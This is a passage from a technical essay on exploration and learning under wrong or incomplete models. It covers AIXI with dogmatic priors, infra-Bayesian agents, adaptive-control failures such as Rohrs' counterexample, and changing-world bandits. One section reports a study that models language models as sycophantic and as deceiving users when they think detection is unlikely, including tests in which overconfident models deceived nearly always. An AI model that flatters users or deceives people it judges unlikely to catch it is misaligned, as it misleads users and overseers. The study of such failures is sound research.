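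With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns the punishing world a probability of 99%, no matter how long the agent has been running, and values a departure at less than 0.01. If the left lever gives a reward of 0.05 per step and the right lever would give 1, the agent pulls the left lever forever.

Since π can be any computable policy, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can imitate all of them. For each policy, there is a prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly what the policy would earn in every environment. We can therefore predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing that it is optimal for some universal prior.

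AIXI with a dogmatic prior stops collecting the evidence that would correct it, as a cautious controller does when it turns off. The controller stops because it doesn't take full account of the value of learning. AIXI does, but its prior makes it almost certain that after departing from its current policy it would have no reward to gain from anything it learned. Solving the full Bellman equation therefore prevents turn-off but doesn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior.

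Like the controller, the dogmatic agent can start learning again if its situation becomes bad enough. It may depart from π once it expects to earn ε or less by following it, since it then has little to lose. Until then, nothing it observes can change the relative weight it gives ν and ξ. Watching another person pull the right lever unharmed would not help, because ν punishes only the agent's own departures. An agent like Mentee might escape, since it hands control to its mentor to gain information, not reward, and the mentor's choice could then refute ν.

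To dismiss such a prior as one nobody would choose, a designer needs some account of what makes a prior natural, and Leike and Hutter report that no answer is in sight. They do concede that another of their examples, the indifference prior, is one nobody would choose. It makes all policies equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps by using a programming language in which every program is longer than m, so a longer lifetime would need a new language.

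The weights also need not be extreme. Suppose that obeying earns 0.90, and that departing would earn 0 in the punishing world and 0.95 in every other world. The agent never departs if it gives the punishing world a probability above 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5%. An agent could learn such a belief if its training tasks usually punished any departure from a standard procedure.

A 5% chance of disaster may also be accurate, and we can't tell from the agent's record of obedience. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism as ways to reduce the influence of a bad prior. If the world contains traps, either could lead the agent into one. The destruction theorem shows this for agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. An infinite list of hypotheses guarantees that the true world is included, but the designer must still supply roughly the right weights for dangers that the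 agent should never test.

### Settling on the least wrong model

If the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, and as data accumulate the agent becomes increasingly certain of whichever hypothesis is least wrong. The usual measure of wrongness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / probability under the hypothesis) under the true distribution. The agent's actions affect this average because they determine which data it sees, so an agent that plans with a false model can end up choosing the actions that make that model fit best.

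In February 2026, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, applied this idea to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Their model agent can either agree or be honest. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The agent, however, represents both rates with a single number, θ. It assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world in which they usually like both. If the agent agrees in a share q of its replies, the least wrong value is

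θ\* = q · p_S + (1 − q) · (1 − p_H)

The agent prefers to agree when θ\* is above 1/2.

Suppose that users approve of 60% of agreeable replies and 90% of honest ones. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ\* = 0.6. It correctly expects 60% approval for agreeing but wrongly expects 40% for honesty, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that starts out honest arrives at θ\* = 0.1 and stays honest. Each agent keeps seeing the approval rate it expects, so neither changes its belief, although honesty is a much better policy.

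Occasional probing does not change the agent's preference. If the agent makes 10% of its replies honest, θ\* falls only to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the agent still prefers to agree. It has seen that users approve of nine honest replies in ten, but it must fit both approval rates with one parameter, and most of its data come from agreeable replies. The preference changes only when more than 20% of replies are honest. Unlike the controller of Åström's plant, this agent needs a second parameter, so that it can fit the two rates separately, more than it needs further data.

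When users dislike both kinds of reply, the agent never settles on either. Suppose the approval rate is p_S = 20% for agreement and p_H = 40% for honesty. A period of agreeing gives θ\* = 0.2, which favours honesty, and a period of honesty gives θ\* = 0.6, which favours agreement again. Xu and colleagues show that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if and only if p_H is above 1/2 and p_S is below it. For an agent with a correct model, p_H exceeding p_S would be enough.

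They also model an agent that chooses between honesty, which earns 10, and deception, which earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if somebody detects it. Deception earns more on average only if the chance of detection is below 45%. If the agent can't represent a chance above 10%, but people actually catch it 90% of the time, the closest value it can represent is 10%. It therefore expects to gain 80 from each deception but loses 80 on average, and no amount of evidence changes its behaviour. An agent that can't represent a chance below 90% never deceives, so it never finds out whether deception would have earned more.

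Xu and colleagues recommend using dogma deliberately, by building this kind of pessimism into agents. In the case of deception, designers lose little if an agent never learns how often it could deceive them successfully. But they have to know in advance which actions the agent should be pessimistic about.

The researchers tested both models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the sycophancy test, a language model spent 50 steps answering users who had made factual errors. After each reply it saw whether the reply had won approval, and it could see its ten latest results. The researchers ran the test with 100 combinations of approval rates for honesty and agreement. Sycophancy was close to zero when honesty usually won approval and agreement usually didn't. The results varied widely when both usually won approval, and the language models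 switched between the two most often when neither did.

These results match the theory but don't rule out other explanations. A model that repeated whatever had recently won approval, and changed after disapproval, would behave in much the same way, even though it doesn't use one number for both rates.

In the deception tests, the researchers set the models' beliefs through the system prompt. Overconfident models deceived nearly 100% of the time even as detection approached certainty, and pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with a wide range of possible beliefs deceived less as the risk rose, but many continued past the threshold of 0.45. None of these tests changed the models' weights, so the extreme cases may show only that a model acts on the beliefs set in its prompt. The experiments do not show whether training leaves language models with such limits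 on their beliefs.

### Agents that suspect something is missing

A false model can also lead an agent to the observation that refutes it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, March 2026) compares two stories. In one, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. It expects a utility of 9 from a day with the ritual and 0 from a day without it. Every sunrise confirms the belief, and the tribe could discover its error only by skipping the ritual. In the other, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras without considering that people might breed them. He expects the bounty to raise his utility from −2 to −1. Breeding increases the number of snakes, his utility falls to −5, and he withdraws the bounty.

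Neither the tribe nor the governor meant to experiment. The governor learned by accident, as many controllers do, because the best action under his false model happened to reveal that the model was false. The tribe is in what Halpern and colleagues call a steady state, in which the best action under the agent's beliefs produces no evidence that would change those beliefs.

The third example has no steady state. An agent believes that either the right action succeeds 75% of the time and the left one 50%, or the reverse. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, the results increasingly favour the hypothesis that left is better, so it switches to left, where the same thing happens in reverse. Every result is possible under both hypotheses, so the agent never rejects both, and it keeps switching between the actions forever. The switching does no harm here because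 the actions are equally good, but the example shows that an incomplete list of hypotheses can cause endless experimenting as well as too little.

So far, these agents have been certain that the truth is on their list. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects it is not. Such an agent can't assign probabilities to worlds it has never thought of, but it can guess how likely each action is to surprise it, and how much a surprise would be worth. The value of an action is then

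s · v + (1 − s) · (value of the action under current beliefs)

where s is the chance that the action reveals something unforeseeable, and v is the estimated value of that discovery.

The tribe's choice shows how much depends on these guesses. With a discount factor of 0.9, performing the ritual every day is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping it once, without any surprise, is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Suppose that only skipping can cause a surprise. Skipping is then the better choice if

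s · v + (1 − s) · 81 > 90

If a sunny day without the ritual is worth 10, the true value of the discovery is 100. A tribe that guesses this value correctly should skip the ritual only if it puts the chance of a surprise above 47%. If it guesses that v is 200, a chance of 8% is enough. If it fears that the surprise would be a disaster and puts v below 90, it should never skip the ritual, however likely it thinks a surprise is.

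An agent that suspects its list of hypotheses is incomplete therefore can't infer from this alone whether to probe more or less. Halpern and colleagues note that such an agent finds novel options attractive only when its familiar ones yield low rewards, which is also when the dogmatic agent may depart from its policy. They give no rule for choosing s or v, and in a world with traps, v may be what the agent most needs to know.

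### Sets of worlds and worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, lets an agent work with partial descriptions of the world. A hypothesis can be a set of worlds, such as all those in which a lever pays out between 40% and 80% of the time. Such a description can be true of a world far too complicated for the agent to represent. The agent assigns no probabilities to the worlds within the set because it has no grounds for any, which is called Knightian uncertainty. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward across these worlds, and it chooses the policy for which this is highest.

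Worst-case choice has a known difficulty with learning. An observation can change which world is the worst, and the agent may then abandon the plan it had originally judged best. The infra-Bayesian update rule is designed to prevent this. It represents each possibility as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and values a return f at

λ · (average of f under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some possible histories, the rule removes them from μ and adds to b the value the agent had expected from them. It then rescales the result. Later comparisons therefore still take this value into account. If the set contains only one possibility, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

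Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). In one test, the agent chose between two levers, or arms, whose chances of paying out could change at every step, perhaps under an opponent's control. The agent's only information was that the first arm's chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. It always pulled the second, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if it repeatedly observed the first arm paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an opponent could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout. But if there is no opponent, the agent ignores evidence it could have used. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform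 prior would choose the second arm too.

The trap experiment shows a clearer difference between the agents. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, pulling the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is safe or risky.

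| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulls the trapped arm until the first catastrophe. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, hardly helps, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids most of these losses but does badly in safe worlds. Its median regret there is 39.6 out of a possible 40, because it works out which arm is better and then avoids it. If the medians are typical, the infra-Bayesian agent does better on average than the Bayesian agent that expects safety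 when more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

However, both agents' lists included safe and risky worlds from the start, so the experiment tests a badly weighted list, as in Leike and Hutter's example, rather than an incomplete one.

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent in a kind of world that ordinary lists of hypotheses leave out, one that responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 10 units of reward in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box, which contains 1 unit. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested. But the researchers had told it the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it had nothing to learn.

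The worst case also depends on which worlds the designer puts in the set. In Heaven or Hell, either untried action may be the fatal one, so both have the same worst case and the rule gives no reason to prefer one. If the set contains every computable world, some world punishes each policy, so all policies look equally bad. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave much of the world undescribed, but the designer still has to rule out enough imaginary dangers for the agent to act.

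### Rohrs' counterexample

Control engineers had already met the problem of the missing world, because the equations for a real plant are never complete either. Around 1980, they had proofs that several adaptive controllers were stable. Each proof assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which determines how far its output can lag behind fast inputs. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, asked what would happen if this assumption were slightly wrong. They simulated the plant

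y = [2 / (s + 1)] · [229 / (s² + 30s + 229)] · u

Each bracket describes how one part of the plant responds to signals of different speeds. The controller's model contained only the first bracket. The second is close to 1 for slow signals, which makes the model nearly exact for them, but adds a delay to fast signals.

The controller had two gains, one multiplying the command and the other the plant's output. It adjusted both to make the plant respond like a chosen reference model. Each gain changed at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplied.

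Rohrs and colleagues found two ways for this to fail. One is a command that oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the controlled plant lags by half a cycle, so corrections push in the wrong direction and reinforce the error. This command made the system unstable, while a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not.

The other failure requires only a persistent disturbance, at any frequency. With a constant command and a small oscillating disturbance, the output seemed to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting until the system became unstable. The tracking error and the output both contained the disturbance's oscillation, so their product had a nonzero average, which the controller kept adding to the gain. No value of the gain could remove the disturbance, but the rule kept adjusting it as if a wrong gain had caused every error. Halving the disturbance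 that remains in the output makes the drift take four times as long, but doesn't stop it. The controller appeared to work well until it failed, so its good performance was not evidence that its model was adequate.

The 1983 report concluded that, unless this changed, such algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the journal version two years later, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) allowed their use where designers could guarantee stability, for example by switching to a known backup controller. Brian Anderson later described Rohrs' example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson judges that practitioners had good reason for their distrust, but also explains the failures and how to avoid them.

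### Robust adaptation and the return of probing

Most of the remedies limit what the controller learns. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. Projection keeps the gains within limits the designer sets in advance. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that for simple plants with a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs' example, projection keeps every signal bounded, whatever the command.

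Another remedy, σ-modification, adds a leak that pulls the estimate back towards zero:

rate of change of the estimate = (usual correction) − σ · (estimate)

If a disturbance pushes the estimate up by 0.01 per second and the leak rate σ is 0.1, the estimate settles at 0.1 instead of growing forever. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows why designers accept the leak. In its simulations, a controller without the leak regulated the output very well, but its internal estimates grew without bound under a persistent disturbance. The leak makes the controller less accurate, however. According to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), the controller's estimates are no longer reliable, and the designer can't calculate the size of the remaining error in advance because it depends on the unknown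 parameter.

The alternative is to supply better data. Rohrs and colleagues thought in 1985 that the only way to counter the drift might be to swamp the disturbance with probing inputs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives a condition of this kind, which Kumpati Narendra and Anuradha Annaswamy proved in 1986:

(level of persistent excitation) > k₀ · (largest disturbance)

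Here k₀ is a constant, and persistent excitation means that the signals keep varying enough to reveal all the unknown parameters. When the condition holds, every signal stays bounded. For some systems and disturbances that violate it, the gain can grow without limit.

Probes also have to be strong at low frequencies, where the model is nearly correct. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the fast inputs that destabilised their controller still passed the usual test for sufficient excitation. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Åström gave designers the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". He advised them to monitor the data and, when the data are not informative enough, either to add perturbations, as dual control theory suggests, or to switch adaptation off.

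The designer's hypotheses can be incomplete for both plants and open-ended worlds, but a plant's designer knows more about where the gaps are. Rohrs and colleagues assumed that every plant has unmodelled dynamics at sufficiently high frequencies, so an engineer can keep commands and probes slow and lose little. Anderson adds that a model identified from a plant's data may be valid only for a restricted range of controllers, which is a reason to change a controller gradually. A software agent can also make small changes, but it has no measure like frequency for predicting where its model will fail. The model may fail on an old file format, a rarely used tool or another person's account, and the agent may not know which of these to avoid when probing.

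## Whether what a probe teaches stays true

A model that was correct when an agent built it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. The value of a probe therefore depends on how many decisions it can improve before the world changes. An agent on the open internet may learn a price, the location of a file or a customer's preference, and each can go out of date at a different speed.

### Two coins

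*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) isolates this effect in a simple game. At each step an agent tosses one of two coins and earns a dollar for heads. The steady coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the agent knows this. The changing coin comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. One toss reveals which kind it is, but with probability q = 0.99 somebody replaces it with a random coin from the bag before the next step. The agent knows q but can't see the replacements.

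A toss of the changing coin earns 50 cents on average, and what it reveals is almost certainly useless one step later. The best policy is to toss the steady coin forever, which earns 99 cents per step, though the agent learns nothing from it. Thompson sampling averages at most 75 cents per step, because in at least 49.5% of its draws from the agent's beliefs the changing coin always lands heads, so the agent tosses it. Liu and colleagues also describe a game with many changing coins, taken from a bag in which only 1% always land heads. Nearly every draw from the agent's beliefs then includes some coin that always lands heads, and the agent earns at most 2 cents per step.

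The information is more useful when the coin is replaced less often. After a winning toss, the changing coin lands heads again unless somebody replaces it with a coin that always lands tails. The coin is replaced with probability q, and the new one always lands tails with probability 1/2, so the chance of heads is 1 − q/2. This is better than 0.99 only if q is below 0.02.

This is the condition for continuing after a win, and the condition for trying the coin at all is stricter. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the current changing coin, has unlimited time, and would keep tossing the coin until it landed tails.

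- The first toss earns 0.50 on average instead of 0.99, a loss of 0.49.
- If it lands heads, the agent makes another 2/q tosses on average. Each is worth 0.01 − q/2 more than a toss of the steady coin, so the total gain is 0.02/q − 1.
- Heads has probability 1/2, so the probe pays only if ½ · (0.02/q − 1) is above 0.49, which requires q to be below about 0.0101.

With q = 0.005, a win is worth $3 and the probe gains $1.01 on average. With q = 0.015, a win is worth 33 cents and the probe loses 32 cents on average, even though a win would still make the changing coin the better next bet.

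### Sampling the future

Many algorithms for changing worlds give less weight to old observations, keep only a recent window of them, or restart when they detect a change. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods improve the agent's estimate of each action's current reward but don't change how it explores. Such an agent still tosses the changing coin too often because it doesn't consider how long what it learns will stay true.

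Their alternative, predictive sampling, has three steps:

1. Draw a possible sequence of all future rewards from the agent's beliefs.
2. Calculate what each action would be expected to pay now if that future were the true one.
3. Take the action with the highest result.

If the agent has no recent information about the changing coin and q is 0.99, a future in which the coin wins on the next toss raises the coin's chance of winning now from 0.5 to only 0.505. No sampled future can raise it to the steady coin's 0.99, so the agent always tosses the steady coin. If q is 0.001, the same future raises the chance to 0.9995, and the agent tries the changing coin. In a world that never changes, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling choose the same way.

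Predictive sampling also works when payoffs drift gradually. Suppose that at each step, an action's average payoff keeps a fraction γ of its deviation from its long-run average and gets a random push. Thompson sampling draws the current payoff with the full variance of the agent's beliefs, while predictive sampling uses only the part of that variance that future rewards could explain. If the agent has no data yet, and the payoffs and measurement noise both have variance 1, this part is 56% of the full variance for γ = 0.9 and 0.5% for γ = 0.1. The agent therefore explores the slowly changing action much more. In simulations of 1,000 steps, predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling for every pair of γ values tested.

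Its regret bound compares the agent with an oracle that sees all future rewards. The bound grows with the square root of the product of the number of actions, the number of steps, and the total predictive information. Predictive information is what each new set of rewards reveals about later ones, beyond what earlier rewards revealed. In a fixed world this total is finite, so regret grows no faster than the square root of time and the average loss per step approaches zero. If the world keeps changing at a moderate rate, new information keeps appearing and the bound grows in proportion to time. Liu and colleagues prove that in some of these worlds every policy's regret grows this fast. If somebody replaces every coin at every step, no observation predicts anything and the bound is zero, so by this measure worlds that change at a moderate rate are the hardest.

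The guarantee is loose, though. In a version of the game where the steady coin pays 90 cents, it shows that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling only when q is above 0.85. Predictive sampling also ignores the cost of a probe. In the original game, it starts trying the changing coin whenever q is below 0.02, but by the calculation above, a probe from ignorance loses money unless q is below 0.0101. Between these values the agent explores too much, although this loses it less than a cent per step.

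*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) presents a method that weighs immediate reward against information about which actions will be best later. In one example, payoffs change independently every round, so exploration is futile. The method avoids it and earns 0.35 per round, compared with 0.325 for Thompson sampling. Another example has six actions and a single change halfway through 100 rounds. The sixth action is never the best before the change, but its average payoff shows which action will be best afterwards. An agent using the method tries the sixth action early and has almost no regret after the change. Thompson sampling does not deliberately explore that action, because it is not a candidate for the best action at the time. An observation that has no immediate use can therefore become valuable later, provided the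 agent knows how the present and the future are connected.

Planning can't help when past results carry no information about future ones. *Quick-Draw Bandits* (2025) reports that when payoffs were uncorrelated between rounds, every policy tested did only as well as random choice. When roughly the last ten rounds were relevant, a policy designed for changing payoffs clearly beat the others.

### Drifting plants, forgetting and bursting

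Control engineers dealt with short-lived information long before this work. *Optimal Adaptive Control Methods for Structurally Varying Systems* (Sarris and Athans, 1973) studies a plant whose unknown parameters take a small random step every period. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such a plant, updates the uncertainty in two stages. For a single unknown gain, the measurement first reduces the variance from P to P′ by the same rule as for a constant gain, 1/P′ = 1/P + u²/σ². The drift then adds R, the variance of one random step, so the next period starts with a variance of P′ + R. If the input u stays the same size, the variance settles at the level where each measurement reduces it by R. The results below are for σ² = 1, R = 0.01 and an estimated gain of 1.

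| Size of the input | Variance settles at | Cautious factor m²/(m² + P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 10.005 | 0.09 |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 0 |

When the gain drifts and inputs are small, making the inputs ten times smaller makes the variance of the gain estimate about ten times larger, which deepens the turn-off. Weak inputs eventually produce a good estimate of a constant gain if they don't shrink too quickly, but they may never do so for a drifting gain, so Ritschel advises reserving cautious control for nearly constant plants. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, conclude that a successful approximate controller must be able to consider how the parameters will change in future.

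A designer who doesn't know R often uses exponential forgetting instead. In every period, the estimator multiplies the weight of all old data by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, the weights add up to about 100 observations, however long the controller has been running. This keeps old data from dominating the estimate long after the plant has changed.

Forgetting works well as long as informative data keep arriving. But suppose the plant rests at its target for 1,000 periods with inputs near zero. The estimator keeps discarding old data and gets almost nothing to replace them, so the variance grows by a factor of about 23,000. When a disturbance arrives, the estimator gives the new measurement nearly all the weight, and the estimate may jump to a very wrong value. The controller acts on this value and the plant begins to oscillate. The oscillation is large enough to reveal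 the true parameters, so the estimate recovers, the plant settles, and the estimator begins to lose information again. Engineers call these episodes bursting.

Bursting can also happen without forgetting, if the estimator keeps correcting its parameters by a fixed fraction of each new error. As in the earlier example, a steady feedback law may reveal only the combination a − bk. Noise can then push the estimates of a and b far without changing that combination. Performance looks normal until the estimates imply an unstable controller. Unlike the drift in Rohrs' counterexample, this can happen even when the equations in the controller's model are complete.

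Åström's advice to add probes or switch off adaptation when data are uninformative applies here too. Another remedy is to forget old data only in the directions where new data arrive. A software agent that deleted its notes by age alone would make the same mistake as the simple estimator, losing most of what it knew about the parts of its work where nothing had happened for a while.

### An agent smaller than its world

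A controller keeps learning when the plant's parameters drift. According to the big world hypothesis, most agents would have to keep learning even if the world's rules were fixed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the hypothesis from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who proposed in 2024 that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't store the full solution, so it does better to keep a rough one and adjust it as its circumstances change, which researchers call tracking.

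Suppose the world follows the fixed rule y = x², but the agent can remember only a straight line. The best line has a slope of 2 near x = 1 and 10 near x = 5. To the agent, the slope looks like a drifting parameter, but the rule stays the same and the agent's own movements determine the drift.

In December 2025, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalized the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as part of the environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose simple rules can carry out any computation. The environment is unbounded, but the agent occupies a finite region of it, so its capacity is finite. Adding memory increases that capacity, but there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce.

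Their other result is that an agent is suboptimal if it stops learning. It applies to agents that pursue a particular objective, interactivity, which is

(complexity of future behaviour) − (complexity of future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Complexity can't be computed exactly in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction error instead. In practice, they measure interactivity as the error of a predictor that has stopped learning minus the error of one that keeps learning. If the agent stops learning, the two errors are equal and its interactivity is zero.

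The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of objective, and it does not show that an agent pursuing ordinary reward must keep learning. In Liu and colleagues' game, an agent that always tosses the steady coin learns nothing, yet no agent could do better on average. A world can be far too large to model and still have a simple, permanent policy that works well. The result about capacity is more general. It means no embedded agent can exactly represent its whole environment, which AIXI's hypothesis class was supposed to make possible.

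*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that neural networks converge on the same description of reality as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator could transfer to the real world without further learning. But a shared description of how the world works would still leave out many facts that change, such as today's prices or who is on duty.

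### When to retain and when to adapt

An agent with limited capacity also has to decide how much of the past to keep. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on all its tasks so far with one that starts afresh on each task. The paper judges each learner by its average error over its lifetime, so both slow learning and poor final results count against it.

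Retaining old data usually gives the learner a head start. But if the tasks conflict, it must also accept a compromise between them, and this leaves some extra error on the current task even after training has converged. The number of steps at which the two effects cancel is

(extra error accumulated while starting afresh) / (lasting extra error per step from retaining)

For example, if starting afresh adds 200 units of error in total and retaining adds 0.1 per step, the break-even point is 2,000 steps, and starting afresh is better on longer tasks. If retaining leaves no lasting error, there is no break-even point.

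The experiments fit this pattern. On photographs of ten types of object taken between 2004 and 2014, where the changes were gradual, the retaining learner averaged 68.1% accuracy and the fresh one 46.5%. With four times as many training steps per task, the gap narrowed to 73.2% against 64.1%. On five unrelated image collections, the fresh learner did better, averaging 47.0% against 43.0%. On ten robot tasks, the fresh learner succeeded 51.4% of the time and the retaining learner 27.4%, although the results varied a lot. The theory assumes that the learner knows when one task ends and the next begins, but an agent in an open-ended world often would not know this.

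Lanzillota and colleagues also ask how many recent tasks a learner should train on if it can choose a window. In their mathematical model, the answer depends on how the best solution moves:

- If it stays within a bounded region, the learner should keep everything.
- If it moves at a constant speed in one direction, the learner should keep only the latest task.
- If it wanders at random, the best window is finite. In their simulations, this was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten, 2 when it lasted a hundred and 1 when it lasted a thousand.

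They conclude that every rule for keeping data contains an implicit prediction. Training on everything assumes that the future will resemble the whole past, while starting afresh assumes that only the current task is informative. They propose making the prediction explicit and letting the learner improve it.

When the solution moves at constant speed, discarding old tasks is best for a learner that averages over its window. A learner that knew the speed was constant could use old tasks to calculate that speed and predict the next solution. How long an observation stays useful therefore depends on the agent's model of change as well as on the world.

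### When the law of change is unknown

Someone who sees an open-ended world as a larger dual control problem can accept all of this. Sarris and Athans included drift in their equations and showed that dynamic programming can solve the problem in principle, though not in practice beyond a single step. Liu and colleagues' agent knows q from the start, but an agent that doesn't could treat it as one more unknown. In *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to predict how the agent's model of rewards will change. Their method outperformed its rivals on two real recommendation datasets, one covering a week and the other two months. Song and colleagues can also train their agent on records of past environments. If the pattern of change is stable, an agent with enough examples can learn how long its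 knowledge is likely to last.

But learning the pattern also costs money. Suppose an agent wants to know whether q is 0.005, which makes probing worthwhile, or 0.015, which doesn't. In 400 tosses of the changing coin, the coin switches sides once on average in the first case and three times in the second. If the agent judged by whether the coin switched at least twice, it would be wrong about a quarter of the time when q is 0.005 and a fifth of the time when q is 0.015. The 400 tosses lose about $196 compared with the steady coin. If q is 0.005, the best schedule of probes gains only about 0.13 cents per step, so the agent would need about 150,000 steps to recover that loss. A better-designed test would lose less, but any such test recovers its loss only if q itself stays the same for long enough.

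If q can change too, the agent needs a law for how q changes, and then perhaps a law for how that law changes. A Bayesian agent can add any number of levels, but at the top it has to assume something that it doesn't learn. Sarris and Athans wrote that their problem was not completely formulated until they had specified how the parameters would vary. They then assumed independent random steps with a known R, and left the choice of R to other work.

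The analogy with dual control therefore holds when the world changes, even at an unknown rate, as long as the agent's hypotheses include the true pattern of change. It fails when they don't, or when the pattern shifts before the agent can learn it. A probe of the changing coin has an expected gain of about $9 if q is 0.001 and an expected loss of 49 cents if q is 0.99. The agent's beliefs about the current coin are the same in both cases, so it can't tell from knowledge of the present alone whether the probe is worthwhile. This is a form of misspecification, but it can affect an agent with a perfect model of the current world. It is likely to be common in open-ended worlds, because new technologies, new rules and people's reactions to the agent can all change how fast other things change.

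Some guarantees hold even when the agent doesn't know what form the change will take. Lanzillota and colleagues cite a result by Omar Besbes and colleagues, who bound regret by a multiple of T^(2/3) · V^(1/3), where T is the number of steps and V is the total amount of change. But if V grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, and the average loss per step no longer approaches zero.

An agent can also watch for change, and it needs no extra probes to do so for the actions it already takes. It would soon notice if the steady coin began to land tails. But tossing the steady coin never shows what has happened to the changing one, so the agent must try the changing coin again from time to time. The best interval depends on q. After a losing toss, the agent should wait about 700 steps if q is 0.001 and about 400 if q is 0.005. If q is above 0.0101, it should never try that coin again.

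## Whether the agent's cost function counts the harm a probe does

An agent that knows exactly how long its knowledge will last can still misjudge a probe if it doesn't know the probe's cost. In a plant, the designer's cost function supplies this. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's Case IV, the best probe lowered the total cost by 6.50. Suppose the probe had also done 7 units of damage by flooding a neighbour's field, and the cost function did not count that damage. The probe would have been a mistake, but the controller would still have chosen it, and no later measurement of the state would have revealed the error.

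### The right trade-off at the wrong price

How bad the error is depends on how much harm the cost function leaves out. Take an agent whose estimate of a gain has a variance of 1 and whose measurement noise also has a variance of 1. By the rule for Åström's plant, an input u reduces the variance of the estimate to 1/(1 + u²). Suppose that later mistakes will cost 100 times the variance that remains, and that the input itself costs c·u². The total is

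c·u² + 100/(1 + u²)

The agent's cost function sets c at 1. The best probe then has u² = 9 and a total cost of 9 + 10 = 19, compared with 100 for not probing. If the input also harms people or property and the function omits that harm, the true c is higher.

| True c | True cost of the agent's probe (u² = 9) | Best u² | True cost of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 46 | 4 | 36 |
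| 10 | 100 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 25 | 235 | 1 | 75 |
| 100 | 910 | 0 | 100 |

The agent makes the same choice in every row, and it is the best choice for c = 1. When the true c is 10, the probe is no better than doing nothing, and above 10 it is worse. A faster computer or a better model of the gain would not help, because the missing harm never appears in the costs the agent records.

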